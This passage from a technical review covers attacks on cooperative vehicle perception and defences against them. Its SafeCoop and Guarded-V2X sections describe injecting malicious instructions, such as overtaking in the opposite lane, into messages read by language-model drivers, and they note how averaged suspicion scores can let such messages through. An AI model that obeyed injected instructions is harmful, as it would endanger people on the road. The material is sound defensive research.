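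A more basic weakness is that Jaccard similarity gives every object equal weight. Yu and colleagues accept that PRBI misses attacks that leave similarity high, because they consider their effect on perception insignificant. But if the car correctly detects 20 objects in both frames, one ghost lowers the similarity only to 20/21, or 0.95, and that ghost may be directly ahead of the car. An attacker could add 37 ghosts before the score fell below 0.35.

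This problem is easy to miss when test attacks scatter false boxes across the whole scene. Testing under real conditions is also rare. Hu and colleagues surveyed about 400 publications on cooperative driving and found that evaluation still relies mostly on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests.

### Using empty road as evidence

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents more precise attacks, which insert or remove a chosen object. Against early fusion, the attacker uses ray casting, which calculates where each laser beam would hit, to produce the point cloud that a lidar would have recorded with the object present or absent. Against intermediate fusion, the attacker changes only part of the feature map and starts from a prepared perturbation, which makes the attack fast enough to run in real time.

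Their defence compares occupancy maps, which mark where the road is occupied or free. If a sender reports a car behind a truck, but another vehicle can see that stretch and marks it as free, the two maps contradict each other there, however well they agree elsewhere. Comparing maps this way is therefore better suited to detecting a single ghost, or false object, than averaging agreement over the whole scene. It can also expose an attacker who removes a real object, because the attacker's map marks a place as free where other vehicles see the object.

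The comparison must treat unobserved road as unknown rather than empty. Otherwise, every vehicle that cannot see behind a truck would count as evidence against a real cyclist there. The same problem applies to misbehaviour detectors such as MISO-V, which uses neighbours' observations to detect ghost vehicles. The sensor coverage details in a collective perception message (CPM) help distinguish unobserved road from empty road. A dishonest sender can falsify those details too, but then risks contradicting other vehicles' reports.

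Honest vehicles also contradict each other. A delayed report places a moving car behind its current position, where a newer map may show free road. A receiver can correct for the delay if the timestamps are accurate, or it can tolerate differences of several metres. Tolerating them reduces false alarms but lets attackers shift the reported positions of real vehicles or hide ghost vehicles close to them. *GCP* lists occupancy comparison among the methods that subtle changes can still defeat.

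Agreement among senders is good evidence only if the senders are independent. Someone who imitates satellite signals can shift the reported positions of several honest cars at once, and cars that run the same neural network may make the same mistake about an unusual object.

### The phantom red-light violator

*CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for trusted sharing designed around one such ghost car. A car is about to drive straight through an intersection while a vehicle to its left blocks its view. An attacker falsely reports that another car is running the red light in front of that vehicle. The approaching car brakes unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. Its own sensors cannot check the report, but the vehicle blocking the view can see that the road is empty.

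CATS uses this kind of testimony in two ways. The receiving car immediately compares reports from trusted senders and rejects the minority version. Over a longer period, cars also vote on each other. A car votes for a sender if its own sensors confirm the report, votes against if they clearly contradict it, and abstains if it cannot see the place. The cars send their votes over the internet to a central authority.

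The authority classes each vehicle as trusted, untrusted or banned and writes this status into the certificates the vehicle uses to sign messages. Cars ignore an untrusted vehicle's data when driving but keep checking it, so the vehicle can regain trust. A ban requires negative votes in at least two separate periods, each 20 seconds long in the tests, so that one misunderstanding is not enough to ban a vehicle.

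The team simulated 700 seconds of rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with an average of over 27,000 vehicles on the road. Some of the misbehaving vehicles had faulty sensors, and the others alternated between true and false data. In a Boston run with 2.5 per cent of each kind, CATS let through 0.05 per cent of false messages and blocked 0.68 per cent of genuine ones. Across the tests, it let through 230 times fewer false messages on average than the next best system, which relied on reputation alone. However, it blocked about four times as many genuine messages as other approaches. The average time to a ban was under 58 seconds.

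The simulation did not include lost messages. It also used a traffic simulator that does not generate lidar data, so it could not show how often real sensors would lead honest cars to vote wrongly.

The immediate comparison matters most against a first-time attacker, who still has a good reputation when the ghost appears. It depends on having enough witnesses. Suppose four honest cars can see the intersection and one car in ten has a V2X radio. The chance that at least one of the four can contradict the attacker is 34 per cent, but outvoting the attacker takes at least two, and the chance of that is 5 per cent. If half of all cars had radios, the chance of at least two would be 69 per cent.

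Outvoting colluding attackers takes more honest witnesses. Two malicious cars can also use their votes to get an honest one banned. CATS discourages this by limiting how often a car may vote against others. After such an attack, neither attacker can cast another negative vote until well after the victim has returned.

An attacker with several pseudonyms gains no extra votes when the authority compares messages, because the authority links each certificate to a real vehicle. Cars on the road cannot make that link, so an attacker who can broadcast under three valid pseudonyms at once counts as three witnesses in their immediate comparison, enough to outvote two honest cars. Receivers could count only vehicles they can see, but they would then ignore honest ones hidden from view.

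## The view that the driving policy must withstand false messages

Every check described so far lets some false messages through. Detectors miss some replayed messages, and comparing senders' reports fails when no honest vehicle can see the place in question. So on this view, the component that chooses the manoeuvre must drive acceptably even when part of its input is false.

One advantage of training the policy with false messages is that the policy can learn which errors matter, whereas a message check treats errors of the same size alike. A five-metre error in the reported position of a car 200 metres behind changes nothing, but the same error at a merging point can cause a crash.

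However, no policy can recover information that never arrived. Suppose one sender reports a cyclist behind a truck, where nobody else can see. A false report gives the car the same data as a true one, so the car has to respond the same way to both. It can at best choose a response that is tolerable either way. A car that reacts after half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour, but only 8.5 metres from 30. Slowing to 30 near the truck lets the car stop within 8.5 metres of seeing a real cyclist, and delays it by a few seconds if the report is false.

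### Training against learned faults

Random errors prepare a driving policy poorly, because most of them do little harm. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second neural network to find the harmful ones.

In the simulation, four cars on a motorway lane and a slip road have to merge. All four use the same policy, which sets a car's acceleration from its own state and the relative positions and speeds of up to four neighbours. The simulation randomly picks one car and the neighbour it will misperceive. The fault network, which receives the true data for all the cars, then sets how far to shift the neighbour's position and speed as that car perceives them, up to a fixed limit. The cars earn reward for merging and for keeping a suitable speed, and lose it for collisions and for each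 time step. The fault network's reward is the negative of the cars' total.

In one run, the fault network made the car ahead appear farther ahead and faster than it was. The following car overestimated the gap and crashed into the car ahead two time steps later. In another run, the network made the car ahead appear closer and slower than it was, so the following car braked and two others had to brake as well.

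The defence gives the policy a memory by adding a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, which processes each car's observations over time. For every neighbour, the GRU estimates the probability of a fault and the true position and speed. The policy receives these estimates along with the original observation, so it can learn how much to rely on each. During training, the simulator supplies the true values both to the GRU, as learning targets, and to the networks that estimate future reward. The cars do not need those reward networks after training.

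Shi and colleagues trained three policies with random faults, then trained a fault network against each finished policy. The collision figures are the share of runs with a crash.

| Policy, trained with random faults | Reward, random faults | Collisions, random faults | Reward, learned faults | Collisions, learned faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −1.26 | 21.2% | −4.91 | 18.4% |
| New training method, no memory | −0.49 | 14.4% | −5.56 | 10.6% |
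| New training method, with memory | −0.14 | 12.9% | −5.72 | 13.3% |

The learned faults cut the reward sharply but hardly changed the number of crashes, and two of the policies crashed less often. The fault network had mostly learned to cause delays, since delays also lower the reward. A network rewarded only for causing collisions would be a better test of safety.

The team then trained the policies and the fault network together. The next table shows the best of six training runs for the standard policy and for the full method with memory.

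| Faults in the test | Reward, standard | Collisions, standard | Reward, full method | Collisions, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.12 | 13.1% | 1.12 | 2.4% |
| Random | −1.44 | 19.6% | −0.63 | 10.4% |
| From the network it trained against | −1.07 | 17.6% | 0.17 | 6.8% |
| From a new network trained against the finished policy | −5.21 | 21.6% | −1.63 | 10.1% |

The full method is clearly better in every row. Shi and colleagues describe its performance under faults as close to that without faults. Averaged over all six runs, it crashed only slightly more often under faults (12.5 per cent) than a standard policy that never faced a fault (11.3 per cent). But the standard policy is a weak baseline, because the team deliberately made the merging task hard. In the best run, random faults raised the full method's collision rate from 2.4 to 10.4 per cent. These random faults also caused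 more crashes than the learned faults used in training, so that training did not cover the random ones.

The GRU caught 95.8 per cent of faults and raised a false alarm on 0.06 per cent of correct observations. It reduced the average position error from 9.1 to 3.4 metres. Slow changes were harder to detect. The GRU took three time steps to detect an error that grew by one metre per step, by which time the error had reached four metres. An offset already present when a car comes into range would probably be even harder to detect.

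In the simulation, only one car at a time misperceives a neighbour, whereas an attacker's false radio broadcast misleads every car in range at once.

### Votes over subsets of messages

A defence trained against one attacker can fail against another. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) built a filter that flags suspicious messages and replaces them with a reconstruction. One test was a simple traffic game in which up to five cars cross a junction on a small grid and can only accelerate or brake. An attacker reduced the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, and the filter raised it to 96.4. But in a hunting game, the team's score fell by 20 to 30 per cent once the attacker had trained against the finished filter. Training many attackers and filters against each other helped only modestly.

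Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, offer a guarantee that holds whatever the false messages contain. They train a policy that receives only a few randomly chosen messages at each step, none of them false. In use, the policy runs once for every possible subset of that size and produces an action each time. The method then takes the most frequent action if the actions are separate options, such as "brake" and "change lane", or the median if they are numbers, such as an acceleration.

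The median is safe if more than half of the subsets contain only honest messages. For n messages, f of them false, and subsets of size k, the condition is

C(n − f, k) > ½ · C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k messages from n. With five messages, the numbers are as follows:

| Subset size | Subsets | Honest subsets, one false message | Honest subsets, two false messages |
|---|---|---|---|
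| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The method can thus tolerate two false messages in five, but only if the policy uses one message at a time. If three honest messages lead to accelerations of −1, 0 and 0.5 metres per second squared and two false ones both lead to 3, the median is 0.5. The attacker can push the result towards the top of the honest range but not beyond it. Subsets of one message work whenever fewer than half of the messages are false.

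When the car chooses between separate options, the winner needs more votes than there are subsets containing a false message, so that at least one subset without a false message must have voted for it. If each subset is a single message and two of the five messages are false, the winner needs at least three votes. The car can check this at every step, but it has to assume a maximum number of false messages. If the honest senders' messages lead to different actions, there may be no option with three votes, and the guarantee then doesn't hold for that step.

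An action within the honest range can still be dangerous. Suppose a car can steer around an obstacle on either side, and the honest messages lead to steering angles of −20, −20 and 20 degrees. Two false messages that lead to an angle of 0 make the median 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the range can contain unsafe actions. They also give a lower limit on the long-term reward for numerical actions:

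V − (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

V is the policy's expected reward without an attack, V_max is the largest possible value, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. ε_R and ε_P are the largest differences in immediate reward and in next-state probabilities between any two actions within the honest range. In a simulator without randomness, even slightly different accelerations always lead to different next states, so ε_P reaches its maximum of 2. With γ at 0.99, the formula then subtracts at least 198 times V_max, which makes the limit meaningless.

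The method also assumes that honest messages largely overlap. If only one of five honest senders can see the cyclist behind the truck, its message leads to braking and the other four lead to driving on. The median action is to drive on, so the car ignores the warning even with no attacker. This is a serious drawback for cooperative driving, where the most valuable message is often one that only a single sender could have sent.

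The guarantee depends on how many messages are false, not on how many attackers send them, so a single attacker with several pseudonyms can break it. Losing honest packets can also turn a minority of false messages into a majority.

The computation is modest for small groups. Evaluating each of five messages on its own takes five runs of the policy, and evaluating every pair from nine messages takes 36. A car can save time by evaluating only some of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with a certain probability.

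Sun and colleagues tested the method on food-collecting, inventory and image-recognition tasks, but not on driving. In the food and inventory tasks, agents received eight or nine messages and used them in pairs, which tolerates two false ones. With one or two false messages, agents earned rewards similar to those without an attack. Training against a learned attacker did not help in these tasks, and under strong attacks, agents trained this way sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate. This does not contradict Shi and colleagues' result, because their simulation limits the size of each fault, while the attackers here could replace a message with anything.

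### Safety filters and fallback

Another option is to let the policy make mistakes and correct its dangerous commands. Smith, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a control barrier function for this. It is a function h that is zero or more when the car is safe, and the filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

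so h may only shrink in proportion to what is left of it. (This γ is a setting of the filter, not a discount factor.) Suppose h is the distance to the car ahead beyond a minimum gap, and γ is 0.5 per second. With 20 metres to spare, the car may close the gap at up to 10 metres per second, and with 4 metres to spare at only 2. Real filters also include speed in h, because brakes act on speed first. If the policy's command breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that obeys it. If none exists, the car makes an emergency stop.

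Smith and colleagues trained policies in CARLA with delayed messages and then ran them on one-tenth-scale cars. In simulated tests of 50 episodes with a fixed delay of two steps, there were 42 collisions without the filter and 2 with it. A policy trained and tested with varying delays had none. On a three-lane model track with two obstacles, the small cars had no collisions with both the filter and communication, three without the filter, and one without communication.

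In dense traffic, the filter also overrode fewer commands when the cars shared data: 11.4 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent when they did not. The policy evidently produced safe commands more often when it had its neighbours' positions and speeds.

However, the filter depends on the same messages as the policy. If a car ahead reports a position 10 metres too far forward, the filter in the example calculates that it has 14 metres to spare instead of 4 and allows a closing speed of 7 metres per second instead of 2. A ghost car could also trigger an emergency stop. Smith and colleagues enlarged the safety margin to allow for delay, but they did not test false data. Adding another 10 metres to the margin would cover the false position, but the car would also keep 10 metres further away from every neighbour that reports its position correctly. A filter that uses only the car's own sensors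 avoids this problem but cannot protect against anything those sensors miss.

Vehicles in a platoon can fall back in stages as communication worsens. Hasan, Girs and Uhlemann, in *Characterization of Transient Communication Outages into States to Enable Autonomous Fault Tolerance*, classify communication as good, fair or poor. When it deteriorates, a vehicle widens its gap, switches to a different controller, or does both. The controller that relies most on communication keeps a fixed distance, which can be as short as 5 metres, and needs regular messages from both the leader and the vehicle in front. Another keeps a fixed time gap and needs messages only from the vehicle in front. Ordinary adaptive cruise control needs no messages, because it uses radar or lidar.

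The gap determines how late a vehicle can react. If two vehicles travel at 90 kilometres per hour and brake equally hard, the rear one comes 25 metres closer for every second it reacts late. A 5-metre gap therefore allows a delay of 0.2 seconds, or about two missed messages at ten per second, and a 25-metre gap allows one second. Each vehicle assesses its own connection, so those at the back, furthest from the leader, can drop back while the others stay close. Hasan and colleagues also adapt emergency braking to the quality of communication, so that the leader stops as quickly as possible without the vehicles behind running into one another.

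This kind of fallback works well for lost messages but does not react to false ones, which can arrive over a perfect connection. A platoon also needs a detector to widen its gaps after a false message, as in the simulations by Ghiro and colleagues.

### Drivers that exchange sentences

Some research cars use a multimodal language model, which processes images as well as text, to drive and to communicate. They send sentences such as "a pedestrian is about to cross from the right" instead of a feature map. Sentences take little bandwidth, and cars with different neural networks can use them. But a sentence can contain an instruction, which gives attackers a new way to influence the receiving car.

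In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on such cars. Each message describes the scene, nearby objects, and the sender's destination and intentions, and includes numbers for position, speed and heading. Directions have to be converted because the sender's left may be the receiver's right. One language model turns a phrase such as "a red vehicle nearby in front" into an object with a distance, an angle and a confidence value. Ordinary geometry converts these to the receiver's viewpoint, and a second model turns the result back into a sentence.

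The study covers four threats:

- **Disruption:** the attacker blocks some or all of a sender's messages.
- **Delay and replay:** old messages arrive in place of current ones or alongside them.
- **Falsified content:** the attacker invents hazards, moves objects, alters numbers, or inserts instructions such as using the opposite lane to overtake.
- **Forged senders:** invented vehicles support another attack.

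SafeCoop has three layers of defence, all using language models. A firewall looks for harmful content and malicious instructions. A consistency check compares each description with the receiving car's front camera image. A consensus check compares the message with those of other senders, with the car's own description of the scene and with the sender's previous messages. Each layer gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the car ignores a sender whose average score exceeds 2.5.

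Averaging the layers' scores weakens the firewall. Gao and colleagues intend a single high-risk field to be enough to flag a message, and the firewall uses the highest score of any field. But if the firewall gives a message 5 and the other layers each give it 1, the average is 2.33 and the car accepts the message. A dangerous instruction accompanied by a truthful description of the road could produce these scores.

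The tests used 32 critical scenarios in CARLA, each with four cooperating cars. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian halves it, for example, and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6.

| Situation | Score, no defence | Score, SafeCoop | Route completed, no defence | Route completed, SafeCoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 55.94 | Not tested | 72.07% | Not tested |
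| No communication | 34.72 | – | 55.71% | – |
| Disruption | 39.60 | Not tested | 58.02% | Not tested |
| Delay and replay | 42.30 | 46.26 | 58.08% | 57.27% |
| Falsified content | 30.31 | 51.27 | 42.63% | 62.53% |
| Falsified content and forged senders | 35.13 | 52.62 | 49.32% | 65.27% |

Gao and colleagues report a relative improvement of 69 per cent against falsified content, which is a gain of 21 points. Without the defence, cars receiving falsified content scored lower than cars that did not communicate, because they completed much less of their routes. They hit other vehicles less often, at 0.55 times per kilometre compared with 1.04 for cars without communication.

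Forged senders unexpectedly made the attack weaker. Gao and colleagues suspect that longer input lets the language model do more computation, even if the content is useless. To test this, they replaced all messages with meaningless characters, and 4,096 characters raised the score from 34.72 to 40.02. If that result is reliable, about a quarter of the benefit of communication in this study may not depend on what the messages contain.

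SafeCoop only partly supports the idea of a policy that tolerates false input, because most of the protection comes from filtering. The firewall alone raised the score from 35.13 to 49.29 against falsified content with forged senders, and the other two layers added 3.3 points. The firewall did not help against delayed and replayed messages, where the other layers produced the gain. Detection was also weakest for delayed and replayed messages, with an F1 score of 33 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for falsified content and 67 per cent when forged senders were added.

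The defence took 0.98 seconds with GPT-4.1, in which time a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels nearly 14 metres. Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The delay did not affect the driving scores, because the simulator paused until every model had produced its output. Gemini 2.5 Flash was faster, at 0.74 seconds, and more accurate, with an F1 score of 75 per cent. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini took about as long but had an F1 score of only 14 per cent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be faster and more accurate.

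### Filtering manipulated prompts

Language models can also run at roadside units or in control centres, where they summarise warnings and advise operators. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, present Guarded-V2X, a filter for these services. They assume that signatures work and that the attacker is an insider, or someone else whose text reaches the model, for example through a companion app. If an outsider could get a root authority onto the European trust list, as Misell describes, there would be many more potential attackers.

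Fixed rules first block known manipulation phrases and disguised characters. A small neural network then estimates the risk of what remains. The main language model may consult only signed documents and must answer in a fixed format, which software checks before anything else happens. Several judges then vote on the proposed action. They receive only its type, the risk score and the name of any tool involved, so an attacker's text cannot influence them directly. Like a safety filter in a car, this design limits what a manipulated model can do instead of relying on the model to recognise every manipulation.

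The filter let no attacks through in 500 trials that spread an attack over two messages, though the true rate of attacks getting through could be as high as 0.6 per cent. The filter's benefit is hard to judge because the paper is inconsistent about how often models without it failed in these trials. One passage reports 0.6 per cent, and another implies over 34 per cent. If the lower figure is correct, chance could explain the whole difference.

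The filter also blocked 2.7 per cent of harmless messages. It added no more than 118 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases, while a complete answer from a large central model took about four seconds. Dewangan and Msahli exclude steering, braking and collision avoidance from the filter's scope, so it would not protect the cars in the SafeCoop tests.

### The price of caution

A policy that guards against false messages loses some of the benefit of messages even when none are false, as Ostendorf and colleagues found for object detection. In tests by Smith and colleagues, a policy trained for one fixed delay received a reward of 161.90 with one collision, while one trained for varying delays received 139.71 with none. For platoons, wider gaps raise fuel consumption and reduce the number of vehicles that fit on a stretch of road.

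The SafeCoop results allow a rough estimate of when cars would do better to ignore all messages. Communication raised the driving score by 21.2 points when all messages were genuine, while undefended cars attacked with falsified content scored 4.4 points less than cars without communication. Ignoring all messages would therefore give a higher average score only if more than 83 per cent of drives were under attack.

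A selective defence must also be very accurate. If one drive in 100 were under attack, SafeCoop's 21-point gain would raise the average by only 0.21 points. Losing one per cent of the benefit of communication in the other 99 drives would cancel that gain. SafeCoop makes enough detection errors that such a loss is plausible, but Gao and colleagues did not measure how well cars drive with the defence switched on and no attacker present.

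Averages understate the case for caution, because an attacker can choose the moment when a false message does most damage, and many slightly faster journeys do not make up for a death. But averages are still a reason to prefer responses that sacrifice little when the message is true. Slowing down near the truck sacrifices less than ignoring the sender.

The degree of caution can also vary. Sun and colleagues suggest training several policies that use different numbers of messages at a time, and switching to a smaller number when the car needs more protection. The car would keep most of the benefit of sharing in normal conditions, but it would still need a misbehaviour detector or a contradiction between senders to indicate that something is wrong.

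## Whether damaged data reaches the learned model

The first two views call for different training. If checksums and signatures stop all damaged data, a fusion network must be trained on missing data. If some damage gets past them, or if receivers should keep damaged packets, the network must also be trained on wrong values. For damage on the radio link, the evidence favours training on missing data. But the network still receives wrong values, because honest senders misjudge where they and other vehicles are.

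### Matching simulated faults to real ones

Each kind of fault that researchers simulate fits some physical events and not others.

| Simulated fault | Physical event it fits | What the network receives if checksums work |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped bits | Radio noise left after error correction, or a memory fault | A gap if the radio link flipped the bit, a wrong number if memory did so after the check |
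| Noise on every feature | Sending features directly as radio symbols | Does not occur with today's digital V2X radios |
| Missing packets or cells | Weak signals, buildings, colliding transmissions | A gap |
| Late messages | A busy channel, queues, slow processing | Correct but old numbers |
| Wrong fields | Positioning, clock or sensor errors, software faults, lies | Wrong numbers with a valid checksum and signature |

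The noise that AFFormer adds to features therefore has the weakest connection to existing radios. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) offers a better match with SCORPION, a fusion system designed for packet loss, GPS errors and timing errors. One part of the network rebuilds lost features, another compensates for position errors when it merges maps, and a third corrects for timing differences. SCORPION beat earlier methods by 5.9 to 13.2 points of average precision on simulated and real data.

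### What the radios lose on the road

Radios using ITS-G5, the European version of DSRC, lost 3.31 to 6.14 per cent of packets on a 1.7-kilometre test track in Finland, according to U.S. DOT's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025). The same summary gives a delivery rate of 90 to 98 per cent, so some losses may have been higher.

Such figures do not transfer well to other places. *Exploring the Practical Limits of Cooperative Awareness in Vehicular Communications* (2015) reports trials in Sweden, the Netherlands, Italy and Finland, where delivery varied greatly even between sites of the same type, such as two motorways. Obstacles explain much of the variation. In *Evaluating C-V2X Performance and Coverage in Work Zones*, C-V2X reached 2,260 metres with a clear line of sight but only about 500 metres in typical work zones, where vehicles, structures, slopes and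 vegetation blocked the signal.

C-V2X usually reaches further than DSRC. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) reports maximum ranges in downtown Chattanooga of 514 metres for C-V2X and 427 metres for DSRC, which also lost more packets. In *Field Tests on DSRC and C-V2X Range of Reception on Utah Roadways*, Zhong, Cordova and colleagues (2021) found that C-V2X reached about 25 per cent further on average. They measured range as the distance between the first and last points at which a roadside unit received more than 90 per cent of a car's messages for five seconds, so heavier losses in between did not shorten it. Their C-V2X radios also used a channel twice as wide, which may account for part of the difference. The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2024), reported similar performance for both radios on closed courses, where few vehicles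 took part and nothing blocked the signal.

*How Does C-V2X Perform in Urban Environments?* (2023) describes the most relevant urban tests of C-V2X, run with roadside units and vehicles on arterial roads. Delay stayed fairly stable, but packet errors depended strongly on the vehicle's distance from the roadside unit and from surrounding buildings. The team also trained a model to predict the probability that a message would arrive.

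Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) tested whether a laboratory can reproduce the losses. In *Hardware-in-the-loop framework for testing wireless V2X communication* (2023), they recorded how the radio channel changed during a drive and counted the frames (the packets a radio transmits) that two DSRC modems lost. In the laboratory, a channel emulator then altered the signal between the same modems in real time. The frame error rate closely matched the one on the road.

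Later AIT work predicted the channel from OpenStreetMap data plus stationary objects at the scene. *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reports that the predicted frame error rate in a city matched the measured rate very well.

Emulation also lets researchers measure error rates more precisely. *Reliability testing of wireless vehicular communication* (Dakić, 2025) notes that cars send only a few frames per second while the channel changes quickly. If conditions last for one second and a car sends ten frames, the measured error rate can only be a multiple of 10 per cent. In the laboratory, researchers can repeat the same conditions for thousands of frames. Dakić stored the results in a table indexed by properties such as signal loss and the spread of echoes, where a traffic simulation can look up the error rate for each link.

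A fusion network could train with packet losses drawn from such a table, which would be more realistic than dropping every cell with the same probability. Ordinary simulations are less dependable at high message rates. *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance* (Yılmaz, 2025) compared simulated packet errors with US field tests from 2021 and 2022. The results agreed within the margin of error when stationary devices sent a message every 600 milliseconds, but sometimes disagreed at the 100-millisecond interval that safety messages normally use.

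### How much damage there is to salvage

A packet error rate does not distinguish packets that arrived damaged from packets that never arrived. This matters for the second view, because a receiver can use a damaged packet only if it arrives.

*NS3Learn* (2026), a simulation study of newer cellular V2X radios, cites an analysis of their predecessor that attributes lost messages to four causes: the receiver is transmitting at the time, the signal is too weak to detect, the signal is too distorted to decode, or two transmissions collide. Only the last two can leave the receiver with any bits, and a collision may mix two messages so badly that little of either can be recovered.

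Zhan (2026), in *Characterizing the Impact of C-V2X PC5 Radio on Cooperative Driving Automation*, found that packet loss rose when vehicles transmitted at the same moment, because a radio cannot receive while it sends. Training on damaged features would not recover those messages. Sending messages more often also increased the percentage lost but still helped the vehicles cooperate, presumably because more messages arrived in total.

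Delay is also largely unrelated to damaged values. In a test area in Dresden, *VALISENS* (2025) recorded an average one-way delay of 3 milliseconds and a maximum of 5. A car at 100 kilometres per hour travels 14 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. Processing and congestion can cause much longer delays.

In *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026) sent the same video packets over ITS-G5 and a 5G mobile network while driving through Modena. They report that ITS-G5 was faster for 96.7 per cent of packets, although the formula they print would imply the opposite. ITS-G5 lost contact away from roadside units, while 5G coverage was more consistent. For their bitrate figures, they counted a packet as delivered only if an identical payload arrived within 100 milliseconds, so a damaged payload would be counted the same way as a lost or late one.

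### Ways around a valid checksum

A checksum covers the data from when the sender computes it until the receiver checks it. Faults before or after that can still give the learned model wrong values.

Data can be wrong before the sender signs it. The best-supported causes are sensor and positioning errors, and Jiménez and colleagues showed that an attacker can cause positioning errors by spoofing satellite signals. A computer fault in the sender could have the same effect. For example, if a memory error changes the sender's detection network, the sender may report objects in the wrong place and still sign every report correctly.

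**Faults in the receiver's memory.** Cosmic radiation or low voltage can flip bits in a car's memory. In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues studied the consequences in the CARLA simulator by flipping two bits in one of a driving network's weights, the numbers it learns during training.

Researchers tested Learning by Cheating, an experimental automated driver, and OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system available for more than 250 car models. They flipped bits in 1,000 randomly chosen weights of each system, then in the 50 weights that contribute most to accuracy. They counted it as a hazard when the car followed another too closely or left its lane by more than a set distance.

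| System | Hazards, no fault | Hazards, random weight | Hazards, 50 most important weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | 0% | 5.9% | 14% |
| OpenPilot | 0% | 2.6% | 22.7% |

Every hazard with Learning by Cheating ended in a crash. OpenPilot rarely crashed, because it returned control to the driver when its safety checks detected a problem. Clipping the values inside Learning by Cheating to their normal range made it more resistant to faults on all three kinds of road tested.

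These results show that a memory fault can be dangerous, but they don't measure how often one occurs. They also concern weights, while the second view is about received data. The weights in Learning by Cheating take up about 680 million bits, compared with 134 million for the uncompressed feature map that Zeng and colleagues describe. If every bit is equally likely to flip, a fault is about five times as likely to hit the weights as one such map. A damaged weight also stays in use until the software reloads it, while the next message replaces a damaged map.

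Error-correcting memory reduces the risk further by repairing single flipped bits and detecting double ones. A car could discard a map with a detected error, as it does a packet with a bad checksum. Flips of three bits can still go undetected. Memory faults are therefore a weak reason to train the fusion network on noisy messages, though they do justify protecting the car's computer.

**Software errors.** A program can misread a correct field, use the wrong unit or attach a position to the wrong object. U.S. DOT's *Use Standardized Cellular Vehicle-to-Everything (C-V2X) Message Protocols to Ensure Vendor Interoperability* (2025), based on a pilot in Texas, recommends common message protocols so that equipment from different vendors works together. Incompatible equipment might misread values, or it might reject the messages, which would only leave gaps in the data. The evidence is more direct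 for errors in fusion software, which can create false objects from accurate data.

### When honest errors make fusion worse

A research group in Elche, Spain, simulated these errors in two studies presented in 2025 and posted online in July 2026. Both model a four-lane motorway with 60 vehicles per kilometre. Each car has five sensors with a range of 200 metres and, ten times a second, sends a list of all the objects it detects. The receiving car merges these lists by late fusion, using fixed rules instead of a learned network.

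The studies assume the size of the errors rather than measuring them on real cars. Satellite positioning error has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in the good case and 2 metres in the bad one. Sensor error grows with distance. At 50 metres, its standard deviation is 5 centimetres in the low-noise setting and about 2.5 metres in the high-noise setting. The high-noise setting is pessimistic for a lidar, which usually measures distance to within centimetres, but is more plausible for a camera.

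In the first study, *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues let half the vehicles share data and added one type of error at a time. A vehicle counted as found if its estimated position was within 5 metres of the true one. Using only its own sensors, a car found only about 71 per cent of vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its view. Sharing raised this to 98 per cent. Sharing still helped when sensor noise was high, raising the figure from about 50 per cent to about 75 per cent.

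Packet loss made no difference at short and medium distances and lowered the share of vehicles found by about 8 per cent at 500 metres. On average, 3.4 cars sharing data detected each vehicle and 2.8 of their reports arrived, so when one report was lost, another report of the same vehicle usually got through. Large positioning errors lowered the share of vehicles found by only about 3 per cent.

Sharing gave the car a more complete view of real traffic, but those positioning errors also created ghost vehicles, which made the view less reliable. In each 50-metre band of distance, the car detected on average one vehicle too many with low sensor noise and about four too many with high sensor noise. If a band includes the road both ahead and behind, it contains about six real vehicles.

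The second study, *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), was done with Toyota and varied the share of vehicles that send data. Data from half the vehicles was enough to find more than 97 per cent of vehicles up to 300 metres away when errors were small. But some ghosts appeared even then, mostly at short range. The software assumes that two reports from the same sender describe different vehicles, so it never groups them. If it matches one of two nearby reports with the car's own detection, the other can be left over and become a ghost.

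The position error for vehicles within 50 metres grew with the number of senders in every condition. With small errors, it stayed below 1 metre. With high sensor noise, the worst 5 per cent of errors exceeded 4 metres. Some of the increase may come from vehicles hidden from the car's own sensors, and some may come from the way the software combines positions.

Both studies use covariance intersection, a method for combining estimates whose errors may be related. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ with stated variances P₁ and P₂, it computes

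1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P · (ω · x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) · x₂/P₂)

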